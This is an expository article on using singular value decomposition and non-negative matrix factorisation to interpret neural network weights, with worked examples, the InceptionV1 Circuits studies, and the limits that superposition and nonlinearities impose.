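# Singular value and non-negative matrix factorisation of neural network weights: what they reveal and where superposition defeats them

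## Weight matrices, two ways of factoring them, and superposition

A neural network passes vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a series of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by a weight matrix, a table of learned numbers that turns the layer's input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are two standard methods for rewriting such a table as a sum of simpler tables. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations, apply both methods to weight matrices. They hope that each simpler table will do something a person can name, such as detecting an edge in a picture or copying a name from earlier in a text.

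One reason to break a matrix into simpler parts is its size. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiplied out the weights of very small language models until every number gave the direct effect of one token (a word or piece of a word) on another. Many individual entries made sense. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind. The team had not settled on a solution, but they were optimistic that the right matrix decomposition would be informative.

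### What the weights do in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream. This vector starts as a learned vector for the token. Each layer reads it and adds its output to it, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

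The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore have to find the meaningful directions by some method other than inspecting single coordinates.

Two kinds of layer read and write this vector. The first is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives its standard formula as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual vector at one token, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. W₁ turns h into a longer vector, typically with four times as many entries, and each entry is a neuron. σ then acts on each neuron separately; a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. W₂ maps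 the result back to the width of the residual stream. Each row of W₁ is therefore the direction that one neuron reads, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction it writes. Because σ acts on the neurons one by one, the coordinates do matter inside an MLP, and researchers say this space has a privileged basis.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O (for query, key, value and output), but they affect the model only through two products. The QK matrix, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, determines which tokens the head attends to. A receiving token with vector x gives a source token with vector y the score xᵀW_QK y, and the head converts the scores for all sources into shares that add up to one. The OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head copies. Each source token contributes W_OV y, multiplied by its share.

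Both products are large matrices of low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can carry. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the residual stream was 768 numbers wide and each head worked with 64. The OV matrix of such a head has 768 rows and 768 columns, but its rank is at most 64 because everything it carries must pass through those 64 numbers. Factoring the product, rather than W_V and W_O separately, also avoids an ambiguity. The 64 inner coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, because a matching change to W_O can cancel a change to W_V and leave the head's behaviour the same.

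Most interpretability work studies activations, the vectors a network produces internally on a particular input, rather than weights. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares weights to the instructions of a compiled program and neurons to its registers or variables. Weights are fixed, so anyone who has the model can read them without collecting a data set, and a true statement about them holds on every input. But a weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons it connects represent, just as an instruction to add one register to another means little until we know what the registers contain.

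Weights also don't show which inputs occur in practice. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. The researchers multiplied the weights out into direct connections between tokens and output scores, and found that the largest such connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Other paths through the model consistently outweigh this connection, and its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from the same token. But for a part of the same model that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to sensible continuations and helped the model's predictions. The researchers could not tell the two cases apart by the size of the weights, and had to run the model over hundreds of millions of tokens to do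 so.

### Singular value decomposition

SVD rewrites any matrix W exactly, as a sum of terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and each σ is a non-negative number called the singular value. All directions have length one. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The matrix uvᵀ has rank one, and its entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. When W acts on a vector x, each term takes the component of x along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs that multiple of u. A singular direction is one such term, with its two directions and its strength σ. By convention, the terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The number of non-zero singular values equals the rank of W.

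Take the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its input directions are the vectors that WᵀW stretches without turning, and WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 45 and (1, −1) by a factor of 5. The singular values are the square roots of these factors, about 6.7 and 2.2. W itself sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1), and the two outputs are again at right angles. Scaling every direction to length one and multiplying out the terms gives:

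```
| 3  0 |   | 1.5  1.5 |   |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4  5 | = | 4.5  4.5 | + | -0.5   0.5 |
```

Dropping the weaker term leaves a rank-one approximation of W. Its squared errors add up to 5, the square of the dropped singular value, while the squared entries of W add up to 50, so the first term accounts for 90 per cent of the matrix by this measure. No other rank-one matrix comes closer. In general, the first K terms give the best rank-K approximation in the least-squares sense (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2007, *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*).

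That guarantee covers only the entries of the table, not the behaviour of a network that contains it. The shortened matrix sends (1, −1) to zero, so a network whose inputs all lay along that line would lose its entire output while keeping 90 per cent of its weights.

SVD leaves some things undetermined that matter when interpreting the directions. One is their signs, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ is the same matrix as uvᵀ. Bro and colleagues ran two standard MATLAB routines on one small matrix and got opposite signs for the first three pairs of directions. On a table of drinking habits and health in ten countries, in which every number was positive, the first singular vector came out entirely negative. They propose pointing each vector the way most of the rows or columns point. Someone interpreting weights can do the same, but usually wants to know on which side of zero the network's actual inputs fall,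 which requires data. The signs within each pair are linked, since if v maps to u, then −v maps to −u.

Ties between singular values are a worse problem. For example, the matrix that doubles every vector in the plane has two singular values, both equal to 2, and any two perpendicular directions can serve as its singular directions. In general, when singular values tie, SVD determines the space that the tied directions span, but the directions can be rotated freely within that space.

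Exact ties between singular values are rare in trained weights, but near ties have almost the same effect. The matrix with rows (2.01, 0) and (0, 1.99) has singular values 2.01 and 1.99, and its singular directions are the axes. The matrix with rows (2, 0.01) and (0.01, 2) has the same singular values, but its singular directions are the diagonals. Changing each entry by only 0.01 has turned the directions by 45 degrees. If a network responds to two unrelated properties of its input with nearly equal strength, there is no good reason to expect SVD to return those two properties rather than a pair of blends.

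### Non-negative matrix factorisation

In the example above, the top right entry of W is zero because 1.5 in one term cancels −1.5 in the other. Such cancellation makes the parts hard to read one at a time. NMF prevents it by allowing no negative entries. It approximates a non-negative table X by the product AH of two smaller non-negative tables. If A has k columns and H has k rows, the product is a sum of k parts, each one column of A times one row of H, and the parts can only add. The researcher chooses k in advance, and an algorithm then adjusts A and H step by step to reduce the error. Some error usually remains, whereas SVD reproduces the original table exactly.

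Since W has no negative entries, NMF applies to it directly. With two parts it can even be exact, and in more than one way:

```
| 3  0 |   | 3  0 |   |   0    0 |
| 4  5 | = | s  0 | + | 4 - s  5 |
```

Any value of s from 0 to 4 works. The parts are the two columns of W when s = 4 and its two rows when s = 0. For values in between, the entry 4 is split between the two parts. W alone gives no reason to prefer one of these factorisations.

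This freedom disappears under certain known conditions. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) defines a factorisation as unique if any two solutions differ only in the order and scale of their parts. The earliest condition that guarantees this is separability, which *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces to the analysis of hyperspectral images. There, it means that every material in the image has at least one pixel showing only that material. Separability guarantees uniqueness only when both factors satisfy it, and according to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), most data sets do not meet this requirement.

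A weaker condition also suffices, which is that the entries of each factor spread widely enough over the non-negative region, even without a pure example of every part. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), even this is unlikely to hold for both factors in practice, because one of them often has few zeros. Practitioners therefore add a further preference, such as for factors with many zeros, which helps determine the answer. A neat set of NMF parts may thus be one of many equally exact sets, and the others may suggest different interpretations of the network.

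Weight matrices nearly always contain negative entries, so NMF must be adapted to handle them. One option is to split the matrix into its positive (excitatory) and negative (inhibitory) weights, flip the sign of the negative ones, and factor the two resulting matrices separately or side by side. This keeps the parts purely additive. But if the matrices are factored separately, a mechanism that excites one neuron and inhibits another ends up in two pieces.

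The other option is to relax the constraint. One-sided NMF requires only one of the two factors to be non-negative and lets the other have entries of any sign. When the table being factored also has entries of both signs, this is called semi-NMF. Voss and colleagues found one-sided NMF especially effective for compressing the many input channels of a neuron in an image classifier into three that can serve as the colours of a picture. Relaxing the constraint allows cancellation again in the unconstrained factor and makes the uniqueness problem worse. Suppose X = AH with only H required to be non-negative, and let P be any invertible matrix without negative entries. Then PH is also non-negative, AP⁻¹ can have entries of any sign, and (AP⁻¹)(PH) = X. With two or more parts, there are always infinitely many solutions unless an extra criterion selects one.

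NMF also depends on the coordinates in a way that SVD does not. If the residual stream is rotated, the singular directions rotate with it and describe the same computation. But the rotation changes which entries of a matrix are negative, so it changes what NMF finds. NMF is therefore a natural tool where the coordinates are neurons, but its sign constraint has no obvious meaning on the arbitrary coordinates of a residual stream.

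### Features and superposition

Whether the parts of a factorisation match anything real depends on how a network stores information. A stored item is usually called a "feature", but the term has no agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They find "any function of the input" too loose, because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car, and "any property that humans understand" too narrow, because a network might discover a property that nobody has a word for. They tentatively settle on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

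Most work on weight factorisation treats a feature as a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that many features take this form, along with counterexamples showing that not all do.

A neuron or factor is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and a network can use these to represent the extra features. This causes interference, because an active feature makes others that are not exactly perpendicular to it appear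 slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and showed that superposition occurs when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so two are rarely active at once. A non-linear step such as ReLU can then filter out much of the remaining interference.

Under superposition, a single neuron necessarily helps represent several features. SVD is no better at separating these features, because its directions are orthogonal and cannot outnumber the rank of the weight matrix.

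It is less certain how far this describes large language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are common, but they are weak evidence for superposition because they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### When a factor counts as a mechanism

Features are things that a network represents, but weights carry out computations, so it is natural to look for mechanisms in them. A mechanism is a part of the computation that does one job and can be removed without harm on inputs that do not need it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers. Changing those weights changes the output on a text that calls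 for the fact, but on any other text it should be possible to ablate them (set them to zero) without affecting the output.

They turn this into a test for any proposed division of a network's weights into parts, called parameter components. The parts must add up to the original weights. A small number of them must be enough to reproduce what the network does on any given input. Each must also be simple, which in practice means that it has low rank and spans few layers. The test assumes that the best account of a network is the shortest accurate one. A list of all the neurons with their weights is perfectly accurate, but it is longer than necessary, and many of the neurons are polysemantic.

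The small matrix W shows that the test depends on the network's inputs as well as its weights. Suppose that the two input coordinates stand for two features that never occur together, so the network receives only multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Split W into its columns, as NMF does at s = 4. On the input (1, 0), the first part produces the whole output, (3, 4), and the second produces nothing, so the second could be deleted without changing the output. On the same input, the two terms of the SVD produce (1.5, 4.5) and (1.5, −0.5), and both are needed to get the right output. Both divisions split W into rank-one parts that add up to it exactly, but only the columns pass the test. If the network instead received only multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the SVD would pass and the columns would fail, because each input would need only one singular direction but both columns. Since W is the same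 in both cases, no factorisation computed from W alone can determine which division is right.

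## Non-negative factors of the weights in an image classifier

Anyone who factors a weight matrix needs other evidence about what the parts do, because the weights alone are not enough to determine which division is right. In a vision model, part of that evidence can be an image of what each factor responds to. In February 2021 Voss and colleagues described how to make such images and how to factor the weights of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Their article belongs to Circuits, a series that tried to explain InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had already applied NMF to the same network's activations in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), and the Circuits articles extended the idea to weights.

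### From a weight array to a coloured grid

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes input from a small window of the layer below, and the network applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The outputs of one neuron over all positions form a channel. The weights between two layers form a four-dimensional array indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing the output channel leaves the weights of a single neuron, with shape width × height × input channels.

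The first layer has only three input channels, the red, green and blue of the photograph, so a neuron's weights form a small colour picture. In a later layer, a neuron with a 5 × 5 window over 200 channels would have 5,000 weights, and the 200 values at each position can't be shown readably as colours.

NMF reduces the 200 channels to three. The weights form a table X with one row for each of the 25 positions and one column for each channel, and NMF approximates X by the product AH, where A has three columns and H has three rows. The Circuits researchers used one-sided NMF, which requires only H to be non-negative. Each row of H is a group of input channels, and the matching column of A maps where in the window that group excites or inhibits the neuron. Colouring the three maps red, green and blue turns the neuron into a 5 × 5 picture.

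The pictures for ten neurons in a middle layer, mixed4d, show orderly spatial patterns. Voss and colleagues recommend such pictures as a quick check that neurons are learning, but acknowledge that they reveal little about what the weights do in the larger model. A red patch means only that one group of channels matters at that spot.

To find out what the group is, they use feature visualisation. An optimiser starts from random noise and changes the pixels until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. The procedure works just as well for a weighted sum of neurons, and each row of H defines such a sum. Voss and colleagues liken the resulting images to automatic variable names. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) objects that the images can themselves be hard to interpret, in which case the method has only moved the problem from weights to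 features. This is a fair worry when the images are the only evidence, but the best-known application had other evidence as well.

### Two factors for six neurons

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found fifteen neurons in mixed3a, a layer about a third of the way through InceptionV1, that respond where fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other. A sharp microphone grille against a blurred background is a typical trigger. Each neuron prefers a certain orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

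The network could build such neurons from parts that already have an orientation, or by arranging parts without one in space. The team examined the weights and found that most inputs to one detector either excited it on the left and inhibited it on the right, or did the reverse. Every other detector in the family had the same two sets of input neurons, in different spatial arrangements.

NMF served to check that the two sets were real and to describe them more simply. The team factored the weights of six detectors with two factors. The optimised image for one factor shows a generic fine texture and the image for the other a generic coarse one, so they named them the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. They did this for each of the two preceding convolutional layers, and published the five largest neuron contributions to each factor:

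| Layer supplying the inputs | HF-factor | LF-factor |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 (nearer) | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 (further back) | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

The contributions fall off slowly. In conv2d2 the fifth neuron of the LF-factor contributes more than three quarters as much as the first, so low frequency is a property of the group there rather than of any single neuron. Comparing the two columns means little, because doubling a row of H and halving the matching column of A leaves the product unchanged.

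In each detector's spatial maps, the HF-factor excites the detector on the side where it responds to fine texture and inhibits it on the other side, while the LF-factor does the opposite. Rotating this arrangement gives a detector for another orientation. The oriented detectors therefore consist mostly of parts that have no orientation. Two lists of neurons and a pair of small maps per detector describe much of the wiring.

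The maps of the two factors are nearly mirror images. If they were exact mirror images, the table of weights would have rank one, and an SVD would return a single singular direction, with high-frequency neurons on one side of zero and low-frequency neurons on the other. NMF needs two factors because a row of H cannot hold negative entries. The two factors are easier to name than a single contrast between high and low frequencies, but the split comes from the sign constraint, and the weights could be described either way.

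Schubert and colleagues also tested whether the names "HF-factor" and "LF-factor" were accurate. They made synthetic images, each with a single frequency, varied the frequency and rotation, and recorded how strongly each factor responded. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, and rotation had little effect on either. This is better evidence than the optimised images because it covers a range of inputs that nobody had tuned to the factors.

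The team acknowledges that InceptionV1's architecture may partly explain why the factors came out so cleanly. The network has a narrow intermediate layer between conv2d2 and mixed3a, and the team factored the product of the weights on either side of it (the expanded weights). Such a product already resembles a factorisation. But NMF gave a similar pair of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and they note that the pair also appears in models without this bottleneck.

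One input neuron, conv2d2 181, detects texture contrasts, so it has spatial structure. If the network used that structure, the neuron's weights to one of the detectors should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the neuron contributes much like any other high-frequency neuron, perhaps with a slight positive bias throughout.

It is harder to say how far the result extends, because the researchers grouped these neurons into a family for their resemblance, and similar neurons are the most likely to share a few factors. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes its neuron families as ad hoc groupings made by people, some of them only for convenience. Voss and colleagues write that a very small number of components can often explain much of the variance, but their other prominent example, the detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour, is also a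 family of similar neurons.

The two articles also don't measure whether the network depends on the factors. Neither gives the share of the six detectors' weights that the two factors reproduce, or a comparison with random weights. Neither reports how the classifications change when the HF-factor is removed, or when the two-factor approximation replaces the original weights. The HF-factor may well be a mechanism in the sense of Braun and colleagues, but the tuning curves show only what it responds to.

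An earlier study, *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018), had at least compared non-negative factors with a known answer, though it factored measured changes in activity rather than weights. The researchers held each input at its average value and measured how much every hidden neuron changed, then held each hidden neuron at its average and measured how much every output changed. These changes are never negative, so ordinary NMF applies directly. On a network trained to imitate three independent small networks, the method recovered three groups of neurons, each mainly connecting the inputs and outputs of one of the three. The researchers had to choose the number of groups without a statistical rule.

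### Stripes in the last layer

The Circuits researchers also used NMF to draw the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 as coloured grids, and unexpectedly found horizontal stripes in almost every neuron. The stripes were so uniform that the researchers took them for a bug. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found the same stripes in ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

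A horizontal stripe means that a neuron's weights vary with height in the window but hardly at all from left to right. Unlike AlexNet, the striped networks apply global average pooling after the last convolution, which replaces each channel with its average over the whole image and so discards spatial position. Petrov and colleagues propose that the networks learn stripes to preserve some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy.

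They tested this by retraining networks, starting with a simplified one with six groups of convolutions. When they rotated every training image by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the stripes reflect something in the photographs rather than a numerical fault. Removing global average pooling eliminated the stripes, but the final layer needed 49 times as many parameters and the network overfitted. When they pooled only along the horizontal axis, they were surprised to find that the stripes disappeared from the last layer but showed clearly in the one before it.

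The two main interventions had the same effects in InceptionV1 and ResNet50. VGG19 responded to the rotation but kept its stripes without the pooling step, so pooling cannot be the whole cause. The experiments still provide stronger evidence about causes than the work on the high-low frequency factors, because the researchers changed the network's design and saw the weights change. They did not test the proposal that the stripes carry position information. NMF's role was to make the pattern visible, which did not require knowing what the three colours stood for.

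### Costs of working with factors

Voss and colleagues acknowledge that a factor can be polysemantic. For a neuron that detects object boundaries, for instance, basic NMF puts detectors of high-to-low and low-to-high transitions into the same component, although they respond to opposite arrangements.

Activation functions also can't be applied directly to factors as they can to neurons. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a group's total before ReLU does not determine its total afterwards. If a factor weights two neurons equally, values of 2 and −2 give the same total as 0 and 0, but after ReLU the first pair totals 2 and the second still totals 0. Following a factor through the network therefore requires going back to the individual neurons at each activation function.

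If each neuron is factorised separately, each has its own basis. The first factor of one neuron need not involve the same inputs as the first factor of its neighbour, which makes it hard to understand the model as a whole. This was largely not a problem for the high-low frequency detectors, because six of them shared two factors. For other neurons, Voss and colleagues see no way to describe the whole model without converting the components back to neurons, which is also a problem because many neurons are themselves polysemantic.

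The usual alternative to factoring is to look only at the largest weights, which leaves out a long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues did not know how much of the computation lies in that tail, but suspected it could be important because polysemantic neurons exist.

### Singular directions of a convolutional layer

*Branch Specialization* (2021), in the same series, reports an SVD of the absolute values of InceptionV1's weights between its first two convolutional layers. Taking absolute values keeps the strength of each connection but discards whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. The leading singular vector separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the next appeared to follow frequency. This factorisation sorted the neurons of a whole layer, rather than a family chosen beforehand.

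In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) developed the approach for every layer of a classifier and kept the signs of the weights. They flatten each neuron's weights into one row, so a layer with d neurons becomes a matrix of d rows and width × height × channels columns. An input singular direction is then a pattern over the entire window that combines channels and positions. One-sided NMF, as Schubert and colleagues used it, separates the list of channels from the map of positions, so one HF-factor could serve detectors of several orientations. In the flattened matrix, the same texture contrast at two orientations counts as two different patterns.

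Praggastis and colleagues argue for this flattening over a matrix that represents the convolution over the whole image. For the second layer of VGG-16, the whole-image matrix has about 3.2 million singular values, while the flattened one has 64. Across three families of classifiers (ResNeXt, FD-MobileNet and MeNet), a score computed from the flattened matrices also tracked test accuracy much better than one computed from the whole-image matrices. These results support the flattened layout, but they don't show whether a person can make sense of the individual directions.

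For each window of an image, the method projects the activations onto an input singular vector and multiplies the result by the singular value, then averages these values over the image. In most of the examples, a singular vector counts as significant for a class if this average exceeds a high threshold on at least 75 per cent of the class's images. Grouping the singular vectors by the classes for which they are significant gives a hierarchy from general to specific.

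In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the second convolutional layer had ten such directions in four groups. One group was significant for all ten digits, and another seemed to separate images partly by how much of them was background. In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the optimised images for directions linked to living things had softer edges than those for vehicles. Brown, one of the co-authors, wrote in an online comment that the top direction in several layers of the ImageNet version tended to encode a texture common to many classes, like fur or hair, and was less interpretable than the rest. Brown found singular directions "at times more interpretable" than neurons.

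These are impressions from selected examples. Averaging over an image loses track of where a response occurred, and the team warns that its optimised images can smear a signal that is concentrated in real photographs. The team mostly set aside negative projections, although every singular direction has a positive and a negative side. It also did not delete directions to see what the classifier could no longer do. The SVD showed how directions in a layer divide up the classes, whereas NMF showed how a particular set of neurons gets its inputs. Neither group ran both methods on the same signed weights, so their results cannot show which method identifies the network's parts more accurately.

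### What became of NMF on weights

Very little interpretability work since 2021 has applied NMF to weights. In a 2025 review of the field, Braun and colleagues cite the Circuits articles for this use of NMF and say that little work of any kind studies weights directly. Barez and colleagues treat NMF as a technique for activations, mostly in its semi-NMF form. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies semi-NMF to activations to find groups of neurons in language model MLPs.

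*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also analyses activations rather than weights. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

*LILA* (Behera, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applies NMF to language-model weights to choose which neurons to delete when making a model smaller, without trying to name the factors. The method factors the first weight matrix of each MLP, after either taking absolute values or placing the positive and negative parts side by side. One of its scoring rules keeps the neurons that the factors reproduce worst, on the assumption that these carry information found nowhere else. On LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion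 parameters, replacing NMF with SVD in this rule cut accuracy after deletion from 54.2 to 38.9 per cent, but further training closed the gap to within 0.2 points.

*Uncovering Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2023) includes the kind of intervention missing from the 2021 work. It factors a table of how sensitive a model's predictions on each example are to its parameters. The researchers turned individual components back into small changes to the weights, which selectively disrupted the behaviours associated with those components.

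## Multiplying weights across layers, and when the product misleads

The high- and low-frequency factors in InceptionV1 came from a product of two layers' weights, because no single weight matrix connects the neurons at either end. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues call such a product expanded weights. Two layers with a non-linear step σ between them compute W₂σ(W₁x). Their expanded weights are W₂W₁, the matrix the layers would apply to x if σ left every value unchanged.

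In practice the researchers compute the product using gradients. They remove each non-linear step, or replace it with the closest linear one, and have software compute the gradient of a later neuron with respect to earlier ones, which is the rate at which the later neuron changes as each earlier one changes. In a linear network this gradient is the same on every input and equals the product of the weights, so they don't need to know how an unfamiliar model stores its weights.

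Expanded weights are especially useful for bottleneck layers. InceptionV1 reduces the computation in wide convolutions by first squeezing the channels into a much smaller number. These few channels carry so much information that they are often polysemantic, so it is easier to multiply the weights through them and look at the layer before, which has more channels. In parts of mixed3a and mixed3b, a bottleneck with a 1 × 1 window is followed by a convolution with a 5 × 5 window. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) generally treats the pair as a single low-rank matrix, despite the ReLU between them.

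Schubert and colleagues concede in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that removing the non-linear steps is "not a great approximation of the model's behavior". They use the product more narrowly, to estimate how an earlier neuron would affect a later one if the neurons in between were active.

### A neuron that looks for missing colour

The neuron mixed3b 208 responds to image patches with a black-and-white centre. Its strongest inputs come from five neurons in the previous layer, mixed3a, that distinguish black-and-white from colour. Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights back one layer further, to conv2d2, and used a factorisation to arrange the eighteen largest expanded weights in two rows. Together these weights detect an absence of colour in the centre, which is a simpler description than a list of five detectors, each with its own inputs.

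The signs of the weights suggest why the product works here. According to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, almost all the large weights into a black-and-white detector are negative and come from colour neurons, so the detector is active unless some colour is present. If mixed3b 208 adds up several such detectors, each route from a colour neuron passes through one negative and one positive weight, so the products are all negative and reinforce one another.

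The product probably still gets the amounts wrong. Once one colour has reduced a black-and-white detector's output to zero, a second colour can't lower it any further, but the expanded weights count the second colour in full. Voss and colleagues did not report how well the product predicts the neuron's activity.

### Boundary detectors

The same method fails on neurons that detect the boundary between two objects. One cue for a boundary is a change from fine texture to smooth, whichever side is fine. Both kinds of high-low frequency detector, those that respond to fine texture on the left and those that respond to it on the right, therefore strongly excite the boundary detector mixed3b 345.

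Fine texture on the left excites the first kind of detector and inhibits the second. Both kinds excite the boundary detector, so the expanded weights contain one positive route and one negative route, which cancel. Voss and colleagues show this for conv2d2 89, a neuron two layers back. It strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed mixed3b 345, but its expanded weights to mixed3b 345 are close to zero. In the real network, it can excite or inhibit the boundary detector, depending on the rest of the image.

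Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors, and eight of the top twenty take part in boundary detection. So expanded weights show how the network builds high-low frequency detectors but hide their main use, which is boundary detection.

### The absolute value of a number

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to reproduce the failure. Let the input be a single number x, let the hidden neurons be ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let the output be their sum. For x = 3 the hidden values are 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they are 0 and 3. The output is 3 both times, so the network computes the absolute value of x. The weights into the hidden layer are 1 and −1, and the weights out of it are 1 and 1, so the expanded weight is:

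```
W₂W₁ = (1 × 1) + (1 × -1) = 0
```

Using a different linear replacement for the ReLUs doesn't help. If each ReLU becomes multiplication by the same constant c, such as one half, the product is c − c, which is still zero.

SVD of this product finds only a singular value of zero, and ordinary NMF can return only parts that are zero. No other factorisation could recover the mechanism either, because different networks have the same product. If both output weights are −1, the network computes minus the absolute value. If both hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and the output subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero. These two networks and the original all have an expanded weight of 0, so a method that receives only the product must give the same answer for all three.

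A product of zero might make a researcher suspicious, but a nonzero product can also be wrong. If the output is changed to 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the expanded weight is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for a network that copies x. This weight implies that an input of −3 gives an output of −3, but the real output is 3.

Keeping the positive and negative routes separate, instead of adding them, partly fixes the problem. Schubert and colleagues say they treat positive and negative influences separately. For the absolute value this gives +1 and −1, so the influence no longer cancels to zero. But the network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) also gives +1 and −1, even though its output is always zero.

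Factoring each layer separately doesn't solve the problem either. W₁'s only singular direction writes to the hidden layer along (1, −1), and W₂'s only singular direction reads from it along (1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so anyone who matches one layer's output directions to the next layer's input directions will wrongly conclude that no signal passes between them. The two matrices together contain the mechanism, but finding it requires following each hidden neuron through its ReLU.

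The first layers of InceptionV1 closely resemble this small network. The first layer contains edge detectors called Gabor filters, which almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. In the next layer, neurons called complex Gabors are excited by both members of a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. If the two excitatory weights were equal, the expanded weights from the pixels to the complex Gabor would be zero.

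### Gradients that keep the non-linear steps

Voss and colleagues suggest three ways to handle such cases, all of which keep the network's non-linear steps. They left the details for a future article, but the absolute-value network gives an idea of the benefits and drawbacks of each.

One approach is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons. For the absolute value function this is +1, which shows the excitation but not the inhibition, so the researcher also needs the smallest gradient. The search is hard in a deep network because n hidden ReLU neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. The combination with the largest gradient may also never occur on a real image.

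Another option is to take the gradient on a particular example. At x = 3 it is +1 and at x = −3 it is −1, and both are correct. A ReLU network is exactly linear (apart from constants) within each region of inputs that switch on the same neurons, so the gradient describes it fully there. But it doesn't describe other regions, and in deeper networks it can be hard to interpret. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, calls the gradients of deeper neurons "notoriously misaligned" and attributes this to ReLU switching neurons on and off abruptly. Softening the switch when computing the gradient gave much clearer images on several classifiers, but the result is no longer the network's true gradient.

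The last suggestion is to collect gradients over many examples and factor the resulting table, so that each factor stands for one of the main cases. For the absolute value, the table is a column of +1s and −1s, which fall into two groups. Averaging the column instead would bring back the cancellation if positive and negative inputs were equally common. This approach needs a data set and a gradient for every example, and it misses any case that the data set doesn't contain. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) presents a later, similar method. It learns a set of subnetworks that can reconstruct the gradient of the model's error with respect to its weights on each example, with few subnetworks active at once.

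### Where the product is exact

In an attention head, W_V can be multiplied with W_O, and W_Q with W_K, without approximation. Only a sum weighted by the attention shares comes between W_V and W_O, and only a dot product comes between W_Q and W_K. The one non-linear step, which turns scores into shares, comes after the QK product and never acts on the vectors that pass through the OV matrix. SVD of the QK or OV matrix therefore describes an operation the head computes.

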